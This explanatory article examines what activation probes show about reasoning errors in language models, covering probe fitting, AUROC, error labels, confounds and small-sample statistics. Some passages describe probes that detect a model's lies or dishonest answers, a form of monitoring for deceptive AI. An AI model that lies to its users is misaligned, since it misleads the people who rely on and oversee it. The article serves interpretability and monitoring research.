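# Activation probes for reasoning errors in language models: what linear separability does and does not establish

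## What an activation probe is and what is claimed from one

An activation probe is a simple classifier that uses a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict some property of what the network is processing. Researchers use probes to find out whether information about that property, such as a word's grammatical role or a sentence's truth, is present at a given point in the network. Since 2025 several groups have trained probes to tell correct from incorrect reasoning in language models, and some have concluded that a model "knows" when it is wrong, but whether that follows depends on what a probe measures.

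### Activations and traces

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier positions into each vector, and a small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately. Both operations add their result to the incoming vector, so the vector at any depth is a running sum. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) defines the "residual stream" as this per-token hidden state, made up of the outputs of all previous components. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position.

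After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. When the prompt is a mathematics problem, the model's reasoning text from one attempt is called a trace. One problem can yield many different traces because the software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities.

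*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines two models with 32 layers, each of which produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token. A trace of 1,000 tokens would therefore produce 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers, so the experimenter has to choose which activations to probe. Sun and colleagues use the activation at the equals sign, just before the model gives a sum, while others use the last token of the trace. Because attention doesn't extend to later tokens, an activation at the end of the first reasoning step depends only on the problem and that step. Experimenters can fit a probe there to test how early an error becomes predictable.

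### Two ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates and leaves the model itself unchanged. The commonest way to choose the weights is logistic regression. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the label y to 1 if a trace reaches a wrong answer and to 0 otherwise, and compute from the activation h

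p(error | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe on N traces means finding the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (1/2C) ‖w‖².

The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to a trace's true label. The second penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes this penalty stronger (Yuan and colleagues use 0.1). The points where w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane, the counterpart in many dimensions of a straight line across a sheet of paper. The probe predicts an error on one side of it and a correct answer on the other.

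The second method needs no optimisation. One averages the activations of the positive class and those of the negative class, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The score of a new activation h is θ·h. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first subtract the overall mean from the data, which puts the boundary at zero.

The two methods can give different directions even when they classify equally well. Suppose truth lies along one direction in the activations and an unrelated property lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the interference from the unrelated property, which improves classification but means w no longer points along truth. As Marks and Tegmark explain, the difference of means does point along truth in this case. When they want the best boundary for data of the same kind, they correct this direction with the inverse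 of the covariance matrix. A probe can therefore classify well without accurately estimating the direction in which the model represents a property.

### Scoring a probe

Most of the results below are reported as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples backwards.

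For example, a probe for errors might give two wrong traces scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct traces scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one wrong and one correct trace. The wrong trace at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct ones, which gives 3 points. The wrong trace at 0.4 scores lower than the correct trace at 0.6, ties with the one at 0.4 and scores higher than the one at 0.1, which gives another 1.5. The AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the five traces correctly, which is no better than calling every trace correct.

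The definition does not require the two traces in a pair to be attempts at the same problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) points out that when a study collects one trace per problem, every pair compares two different problems.

### From image classes to reasoning errors

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared linear classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' validation error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block. A layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, and its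 random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%, which shows that a probe can do well on activations that no learning has shaped.

Linguists and computer scientists applied the method to language in the same years. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the peak of this work to between 2016 and 2019 and lists syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length among the properties that researchers tried to extract.

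*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) next applied probing to truth, looking for knowledge in a model's activations separately from its output and without using labels. The researchers turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one "No", and searched for a direction in the activations that gives the two statements probabilities that add up to one but are not both one half. The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. When wrongly answered questions preceded the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on that model held steady.

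Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labeled true or false, and always tested their classifier on a topic missing from its training data. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe, though later papers often cite it together with linear probes. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes and only simple, uncontroversial statements. They also altered activations to see whether the model's true-or-false outputs changed.

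It was less clear how well such probes work on other data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a popular test set. Its accuracy fell from 82% there to 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than forty datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a truth direction could arise. Its one-layer toy model is trained on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so distinguishing true from false lowers the model's error in predicting later tokens.

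In 2025, researchers extended probing from statements to reasoning. Sun and colleagues predicted with over 90% accuracy whether a small model would get the leading digit of a three-digit addition right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split long traces into chunks that each end in an intermediate answer, and trained a probe to predict whether that answer is correct. Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues scored whole traces and reported an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B. On fresh problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across the five models for which they report it.

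Probes are appealing partly because they need little extra compute. A model computes its activations anyway, and a probe adds only a weighted sum, whereas the rival method of sampling five answers and checking whether they agree requires five times as much generation. Probes also measure the computation itself, of which the written reasoning may be an unreliable record. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which irrelevant cues steered a model's explanations, or in which cutting the reasoning short left the answer unchanged. In their own data, the models' stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 on correct traces and 4.55 on wrong ones, a difference too small to be much help in finding errors.

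### Seven claims

The verb "know" in the titles of these papers covers a good deal of ground. At least seven different claims can stand behind it.

1. A hyperplane can split the examples at hand. They are then linearly separable, with each class entirely on its own side. The same hyperplane may fail on new examples, because with at least as many coordinates as examples a split generally exists for any labels whatever, random ones included.

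2. The probe classifies new examples better than chance, which makes the property decodable. It may do so by way of a confound, a property that varies with the label and could explain the success, since new examples from the same source usually share it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a stark case. Its two probes both had perfect accuracy on held-out prompts that called for a true report, but on prompts that called for a false one their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986. The first had tracked the answer the task prescribed.

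3. What the probe reads is correctness, and not length, format or another confound of that kind. Even so it may pick up only how often the model fails on such a problem, which predicts correctness well without any information about the attempt. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that works from the first four tokens of a trace and found an AUROC of 0.849 over all pairs, but 0.496 over pairs from the same problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports 0.945 and exactly 0.500 for a predictor that uses task difficulty and nothing from the run.

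4. The reading concerns this attempt and not only the problem. The same information may be there in the words, where no one needs activations to find it. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a classifier working from word counts scored 76% on pairs of answers to the same question, against 71% for the probe.

5. The probe adds to what the text and the model's outputs show. The model may still make no use of the extra information, as a doctor can learn from a patient's temperature without the thermometer reading having any part in the illness. Yuan and colleagues beat a text classifier by 0.79 to 0.59 on the first reasoning step, then tried four ways of exploiting the signal to correct the reasoning, and none worked to any useful degree. That leaves use unproven; it does not rule it out.

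6. The model uses what the probe reads. What it uses may not be a representation of truth or error, so the effect on its output does not settle what it believes. Marks and Tegmark did change their models' verdicts by shifting activations, and they still say that they cannot separate truth from close relatives such as "commonly believed".

7. What the probe reads is a belief of the model. Azaria and Mitchell write of what the model "believes", mostly in quotation marks, but belief has criteria of its own that neither accuracy nor causal effect supplies.

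The order of these claims is for convenience, and a later claim can hold without an earlier one. A probe can reach an AUROC of 0.8 on new examples even if the two classes overlap and no hyperplane separates them, so the second claim can hold without the first. Similarly, a model can use the direction a probe finds even if the probe doesn't track truth. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, and it did worse than chance at sorting true from false on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. When they added the probe's difference-of-means direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary, LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false judgments moved 70% of the way towards those it gives for true statements.

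## Deciding what counts as a reasoning error

An experimenter has to decide what counts as an error before fitting a probe, because the probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. Researchers have used at least four kinds of label. A final-answer label marks a whole trace as wrong if its answer is wrong. A first-error label marks the earliest step that is invalid in itself, such as a miscalculation. A fatal-step label marks the step after which the model no longer reaches the right answer in repeated attempts to continue. A next-output label records what the model is about to write, whether right or wrong, so it has to be compared with the true value to identify an error.

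### Four labels on one trace

Suppose Ana buys 2 boxes of 15 pens and 3 boxes of 24 pens, then gives 10 pens away. She has 30 + 72 − 10 = 92 pens left. A model works through the problem in four steps and answers 82. To find the step after which the model no longer recovers, the experimenter cuts the trace after each step and has the model finish it eight times. Researchers call each continuation a rollout. The counts below are invented for illustration.

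| Step | Text | Valid in itself? | Rollouts reaching 92 | Final-answer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 15 = 30 | yes | 7 of 8 | wrong |
| 2 | 3 × 24 = 62 | no | 3 of 8 | wrong |
| 3 | 30 + 62 = 92 | yes | 1 of 8 | wrong |
| 4 | 92 − 10 = 82 | yes | 0 of 8 | wrong |

The final-answer label covers the whole trace, so an experimenter who applies it to every step labels the correct step 2 × 15 = 30 as wrong. The first error is in step 2, but the model can still recover, as it does in three rollouts by rechecking the multiplication. Step 4 removes the remaining chance of success, although it is a correct subtraction that the problem calls for. Until then the model could still reach 92 by forgetting to subtract the 10, as it does in the one successful rollout after step 3. That rollout's final-answer label is "correct" even though it contains two mistakes, which cancel out.

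The next-output label changes from step to step. Just before the result of step 2, the model is about to write a 6 where the correct digit is 7. Just before the result of step 3, it is about to write the 9 in 92, which is the correct sum of 30 and 62 but not the number of pens Ana bought (102).

### Right answers with mistakes in them

Right answers with faulty steps are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the earliest error in 3,400 solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and 18.8% did on the harder MATH set. On two collections of mostly olympiad-level problems, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. The reverse case, a wrong answer in which the experts found no faulty step, made up less than 1%.

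Of the 1,700 solutions with a correct answer, 521 contain an error. These are a useful test set because a probe that detects errors should flag them, while a probe that detects failed attempts should not. The two labels agree on nearly all the other solutions, so a high score on those does not indicate which one the probe detects.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in the reasoning behind one small model's correct answers into six patterns. In one, the model computes x = −5 instead of 5, but the answer is still correct because the question asks only for |x|. In another, it "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. The most common pattern, with 34 of 131 instances, is using an operation without checking that it is allowed, for example dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Some teachers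 would accept that, so the number of invalid steps in a trace depends partly on how strict the annotator is.

A miracle step, the pattern that gives the paper its title, is a jump from confused working to the correct result. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. They take this as a sign that the model had partly memorised the answers. If so, a probe that predicts correct final answers may respond to whether the model can recall the answer, regardless of the quality of the steps.

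Stronger models from 2025 also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On a set of 32 problems, GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These rates are not typical of mathematics in general, because Mang and colleagues chose problems that a smaller model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning.

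First-error labels avoid this difficulty but are expensive, and experts often disagree about them. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed. They still had to discard about 30% of the solutions, so the remaining labels cover the clearer cases. They asked only for the earliest error, since it is debatable whether later steps are correct. For example, if a model gets x = 2 instead of x = 3, its later algebra can follow correctly from x = 2 and still give wrong results.

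Rollouts are a tempting substitute for expert labels because they need no experts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested that substitution in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by fine-tuning models to score each step of a solution. For the rollout labels, they counted a step as correct if any of eight rollouts from it reached the right answer. They then measured how well the trained models found the earliest errors in ProcessBench, using F1, a score that balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Training on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels gave an average F1 of 40.1. Training on the same solutions with labels from a large language model gave 46.5, and training on 264,000 solutions with human labels gave 56.5. The rollouts and the language model agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of the solutions.

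A rollout label measures the chance of success from a given point, which depends on the model's ability to recover as well as on the step itself. Errors in these labels are therefore not simply noise, because a strong model can recover from a bad step and a weak model can fail after a good one.

### Arithmetic, where a program can check the labels

Addition avoids most of these disputes because a program can check every sum. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, pairs of three-digit numbers that add up to less than 1,000. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the researchers labelled only the hundreds digit of each answer. All but one of the model's 3,329 mistakes on 319,972 sums involved that digit.

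The model was wrong on only about 1% of the sums. Sun and colleagues therefore assembled 800 examples, balanced between right and wrong answers, and trained the probes on 70% of them. The balance helps with interpreting the probes as well as training them. In a natural sample, the model's digit and the true digit would match about 99% of the time, so a probe for one would score almost as well on the other, and no one could tell which it had learned.

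With the balanced data, they could fit separate probes for the model's own digit and the true digit. In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy and the true digit with over 90%. These were logistic regression with one weighted sum for each possible digit, a small neural network, and a "circular" probe, which projects the activation onto a plane and converts its angle into a digit. The probe that the paper calls linear, which rounds a single number, w·h + b, to the nearest integer, failed at every layer. In the deeper layers the digits are arranged roughly in a circle, so no single weighted sum puts them in order.

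Sun and colleagues tried five designs for detecting errors. Some compare a probe for the model's digit with a probe for the true digit and report an error when they differ, and one is a neural network trained directly on right and wrong answers. Most exceeded 90% accuracy and some came close to 95%. None is a single linear probe trained on correctness. An answer is correct here when the model's digit equals the true digit, and one weighted sum generally can't express that equality. The experiment therefore shows that correctness is decodable, but not that right and wrong answers are linearly separable.

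A probe for the true digit might do the addition itself, using the two numbers in the question. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where a neural-network probe could already read most digits of the two numbers with at least 95% accuracy. Probes for the sum succeeded only in much later layers, so the model must have done some of the work in between. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result, and they do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

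The detectors also worked on multi-step problems. Sun and colleagues took addition-only problems from GSM8K, put in new three-digit numbers, and had the model write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on isolated sums were right on about 85% of these steps, close to the 80% to 90% for detectors trained on the steps themselves. The 85% figure is more informative because detectors trained on the steps could have used an equation's position as a clue. The researchers always took the first equation from a trace with no errors and the first wrong equation, which may come later, from a trace with errors. Detectors trained on isolated sums could not have learned this clue. When the model reasoned in free-form sentences, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%.

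Sun and colleagues then used a detector to decide which steps the model should redo. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were errors and 22 were correct. After each flag, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model recompute the sum. With the best wording, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

There were few false alarms largely because about half the steps in the test set were wrong. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums, and the model makes mistakes at its natural rate of 1%. In 10,000 sums, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 errors, along with 990 correct answers.

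Logic puzzles also allow automatic checking, but there the exact label is whether a statement agrees with the puzzle's true solution. Atanas and Liu (2025), in *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability*, built ArrangementPuzzle, a set of puzzles about where people sit and what colours they wear. Llama-3.1-8B solved 67.6% of 10,000 two-person puzzles. A program labelled each statement in the model's reasoning, and a neural network learned to predict the label from the activations at the statement's last five tokens. The network was over 80% accurate at most layers on test puzzles that differed from the training puzzles in more than names and colours.

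Atanas and Liu conclude that language models have "an innate understanding" of when their reasoning steps are accurate. But they label each statement by whether it is true, so a lucky guess about where Alice sits counts as correct even if nothing in the clues supports it. They also report no text-only classifier. The model solved two-thirds of the puzzles, so most of its statements were probably true, and always answering "correct" might also score well.

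### What a final-answer probe detects

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of labels on long traces in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. About 20% of the 4B traces and 17% of the 8B traces ended in a wrong answer. For each trace with a wrong answer, they ran rollouts from the first few steps and then from every second step. They ran 8 rollouts per step at first, and 16 at some steps they re-examined.

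Let V(t) be the share of rollouts from step t that reach the right answer. The best value still to come is

V*(t) = the largest V(u) over all tested steps u ≥ t.

The fatal step is the first tested step at which V*(t) is 0.1 or less. With 8 rollouts, none succeeds from that step or any later one; with 16, a single success is still allowed. Subhnil and colleagues sort wrong traces into three types by where V exceeds 0.1. In a capability gap, V never exceeds 0.1. In a near miss, V is still above 0.1 at the last tested step, so another attempt from there could well succeed. The remaining traces have a single fatal step, because V exceeds 0.1 at some point but not at the end. Ana's pens would belong to this last type.

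Their main probe, the "confidence probe", learns from final-answer labels alone. It is a small transformer with over 15 million parameters, so it is far from linear. It takes in activations from two layers, at one position per step, and estimates at every step the probability that the answer will be correct. With Y = 1 for a right final answer, the best possible output for this training is

g(h₁, …, h_t) = E[Y | h₁, …, h_t],

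the average success rate of traces whose activations up to step t look like this one's. Nothing in this target refers to a mistake. A sound step on a problem that the model usually fails should get a low score, and a blunder that the model usually repairs should get a high one. A probe trained on final answers therefore detects failed attempts, and it can do so without finding any errors.

The confidence probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on held-out problems for both the 4B and 8B models. A text baseline with eleven features, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checks itself or backtracks, reached 0.78 at 4B and 0.77 at 8B. The probe's lead of about 0.035 is statistically clear, but it is below the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues require to count a probe as using information from the activations. Adding the probe's score to the text features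 raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the probe and the text features are not interchangeable.

At a cutoff of one half, the probe missed most wrong traces, assigning them at least a 50% probability of being correct. The number it missed depended on the type of failure.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
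| Single fatal step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. When five traces in six are right, a probe with accurate probabilities will rate most traces above one half, and a stricter cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. At 8B, the probe missed 81% of the traces with a single fatal step but only 47% of the near misses, a difference the cutoff doesn't explain. After controls for trace length, difficulty and the chance of success at the start, a gap of 12 percentage points remained at 8B and 4 points at 4B. The study doesn't test why, but activations may look much the same once a model has settled on an answer, whether right or wrong, while those from a near miss still show signs of doubt.

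The activations alone do not explain why the confidence probe tends to score near misses below traces with a single fatal step, because a second probe on the same activations tends to do the opposite. This "combined probe" is trained on the final answer for correct traces and on the rollout success rates for wrong ones. At 8B, the confidence probe scored the trace with a single fatal step above the near miss in 76% of pairs, while the combined probe did so in only 40%. At 4B, the figures were 67% and 36%.

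Subhnil and colleagues think the training target produces the reversal, since a near miss by definition has a higher success rate at the end. But they did not isolate that cause. The combined probe also has a different training schedule, weights steps differently, and lets each step draw on later ones. The reversal still shows that an ordering of failures by probe score can come from the probe's design, and anyone who reports such an ordering as a fact about the model needs to rule this out.

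### Finding the fatal step

A probe that detects failure might also help locate it, for instance if its confidence drops at the fatal step. Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a length rule, which ignores the activations and always predicts that the fatal step is the same fraction f of the way through a trace. With f = 0.75, for example, it predicts step 15 in a trace whose steps run from 0 to 20. A prediction counts as a hit if it lies within two steps of the fatal one. The median fatal step comes 70% of the way through a trace at 4B and 75% at 8B.

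At 4B, the length rule scored 46.9% on 2,289 held-out traces. A probe trained to locate the fatal step from the activations of the whole finished trace averaged 46.3% under one weighting of its training loss and 45.2% under another. It didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. At 8B, the researchers tested only a probe trained on rollout success rates, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

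These figures don't show that the activations lack the information. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged the five pointing probes trained under the first weighting, the average beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. Under the second weighting, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. In each run, about a third of the fatal steps were also found by either the individual probe or the length rule but not both.

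Two flaws in the data may have hurt the probes' performance. The software took many activations from the wrong place, up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half the traces the activation meant for the last step came from an earlier step. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected positions. The labels are also noisy. Of 815 traces with a single fatal step in a smaller set of rollouts, 84 had a different type of failure in the main set. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the noise matters more than the misplaced activations, and they don't know what score a perfect predictor would get on such labels.

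## Fitting a probe when examples are few

Labelling reasoning errors takes a lot of work, so an experimenter may have only a hundred or so labelled traces, while each activation has thousands of coordinates. A probe can then match every training label even if the labels are random. It may also do well on new traces if the activations of right and wrong traces differ enough. Training accuracy can be perfect in both cases, so the experimenter needs held-out traces to distinguish them, and scores on small held-out sets are easy to misread.

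### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a theorem that counts the labellings of a set of points that a hyperplane can separate. Take n points in d dimensions and give each a plus or a minus, which allows 2ⁿ labellings. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Points drawn at random from a smooth distribution meet this condition with probability one. The number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin separates is then

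S(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and is zero when k is larger than m.

The proof, of which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version, adds one point at a time. Start with a labelling of n points that some hyperplane separates, and add a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels work. Otherwise only one label works. The total for n + 1 points is therefore S(n, d) plus the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the new point can separate. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, which leaves the same counting problem in d − 1 dimensions. Hence

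S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d−1).

A single point can have either label, so S(1, d) = 2, and repeated use of the recursion gives the sum above.

A logistic regression probe also has a constant b, so its hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Giving every activation an extra coordinate equal to 1 turns b into one more weight. The count for such a probe is therefore S(n, d+1).

We can check the formula on the four corners of a square. In the plane d is 2, so the formula gives S(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. They are the exclusive-or pattern, in which a point is positive if exactly one of its two coordinates is 1, and its reverse. Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that if one class stays in the plane and the other is lifted above it into a third dimension,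 a flat surface fits between them. When d is 3, the formula gives S(4, 4) = 16, which is all the labellings.

The models that Azaria and Mitchell probed have activations of 4,096 numbers. In that many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half of the labellings of 8,194 points. Orhan's Gaussian approximation puts the share at 98.5% for 8,000 points and only 1.2% for 8,400. As the dimension grows, this drop becomes a sharp threshold at two points per dimension. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2024) uses this limit to study when a network layer's input can be recovered from its output.

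One hundred traces is far below this threshold, so some hyperplane separates them however they are labeled, even at random. Perfect training accuracy on 100 traces is therefore not evidence that the activations carry information about errors.

A perfect fit to the training traces also doesn't determine how a probe classifies new ones. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training data classifies it as positive and another classifies it as negative. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. So for any held-out trace, one probe that fits all 100 training traces predicts an error, and another predicts a correct answer. If the labels are random, more data reduces the ambiguity only slowly. For a random separable labelling of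 n training points in d dimensions, Cover's formula implies that nearly all new points are ambiguous until n reaches 2d, after which the ambiguous share falls as 1/(n/d − 1). At 3d, or about 12,300 traces, half of new points are still ambiguous.

37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an article on pattern recognition, calls results of this kind beautiful but almost useless, because they treat all labellings as equally probable and real labels are not random. That is a fair objection to averages over labellings, such as the share of ambiguous points, but training accuracy is still uninformative below 4,098 points, because a hyperplane can separate every labelling, however improbable. Cover also left out two facts that favour a probe. Examples of the same category often cluster together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories.

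### When a few examples are enough

The difference-of-means probe makes it easiest to calculate how much these facts help. Suppose the activations of wrong and correct traces form two Gaussian clouds, each with variance 1 in every direction, with centres a distance D apart. The experimenter has n traces of each class and fits θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Each sample mean differs from the true centre of its class by a random error with variance 1/n in every coordinate. The difference between the two sample means is therefore θ = Δ + ε, where Δ is the true difference between the centres, of length D, and ε is noise with variance 2/n in every coordinate. Over d coordinates, the squared length of ε is about 2d/n. When d is large, ε is nearly at right angles to Δ, so the squared length of θ is about D² + 2d/n.

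A new activation from the positive class lies at Δ/2 from the midpoint between the centres, plus its own noise. Its score relative to the midpoint is therefore θ·Δ/2 on average, or about D²/2, and the standard deviation of the score is the length of θ. The probe is right when the score is above zero, and the negative class is the mirror image, so

held-out accuracy ≈ Φ( (D²/2) / √(D² + 2d/n) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The calculation treats the midpoint as known, which makes little difference unless n is very small.

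If D = 2, a probe with the true direction would be right 84% of the time, since the formula reduces to Φ(D/2) when the noise term vanishes. The estimated direction does worse, by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions:

| Training traces per class | Accuracy, d = 4,096 | Accuracy, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 76% |
| 50 | 56% | 82% |
| 500 | 67% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 84% |

The probe with 50 traces per class and 4,096 dimensions would make essentially no mistakes on its own training data. Each training trace contributes to its own class mean, which raises its score by about d/n, or 82 points. The real difference between the classes adds only 2 points, and the standard deviation is only about 13. If the activations contained no information about errors (D = 0), the increase would still be 82 points and training accuracy would still be essentially 100%.

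With the same 50 traces per class in 4,096 dimensions, a larger gap of D = 6 raises accuracy on new traces to 90%. As long as the noise term 2d/n is much larger than D², doubling the gap improves accuracy as much as collecting sixteen times as many examples. A hundred traces can therefore be enough for a property that the model represents strongly but almost useless for one it represents weakly, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which kind an error is.

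Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use real activations to argue that small samples can be enough. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and many negative ones, because serious misbehaviour may be rare in practice while ordinary behaviour is plentiful. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negatives, and the other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340. Compared with training on equal numbers of both classes, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

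The Gaussian model explains this pattern. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the noise term is d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) instead of 2d/n. Adding negatives to a balanced sample can at most halve this term, the same reduction as doubling both classes. For D = 2, d = 20 and 5 positives, going from 5 negatives to 1,750 raises the expected AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84, while with 100 positives the same change adds less than 0.01. These settings are illustrative, but the gains are close to the measured ones. For reasoning errors, the practical advice is to keep all the correct traces when wrong ones are scarce, and to reweight the classes during fitting, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for their linear probes.

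They also had GPT-4o-mini write artificial spam. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Increasing the positives 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated emails.

The word "reliable" in the title needs some qualification. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for current models, and they tested only one layer per model. They also kept only examples the model could answer correctly, so that the probe would detect dishonesty and not ignorance. A probe for reasoning errors can't be limited to such examples, because many errors occur on questions the model can't answer. On spam text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate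 by 3 percentage points.

### The effective dimension of real activations

The 4,096 coordinates of a real activation don't vary equally or independently, so the column for 20 dimensions may be closer to the truth than the column for 4,096. To find out, replace the equal variances in the calculation with unequal ones. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances within a class along d directions at right angles to one another, measured in units of the variance along Δ. The noise term then becomes (2/n) Σλᵢ², so the number that takes the place of d is

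d_eff = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d².

If all the variances are 1, the effective dimension is d. If 20 of them are 1 and the other 4,076 are 0.1, it is 61, and with D = 2 and 50 traces per class the accuracy is 78%. Because the variances are squared, each direction with small variance adds little, but one irrelevant direction with large variance can reduce accuracy substantially. Adding one with variance 30 to this example raises the effective dimension to about 960 and lowers the accuracy to 62%. Standardising each coordinate before fitting helps if the large variance is confined to a few coordinates. Correcting with the inverse covariance matrix helps more generally, but it requires a good estimate of that matrix.

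Other definitions of effective dimension can give very different numbers, so a published figure for a model may not fit this formula. The experimenter can instead estimate the variances from the model and layer being probed. This requires many traces, since 100 activations can vary in at most 99 directions, but the traces don't need labels, so collecting them takes only computing time.

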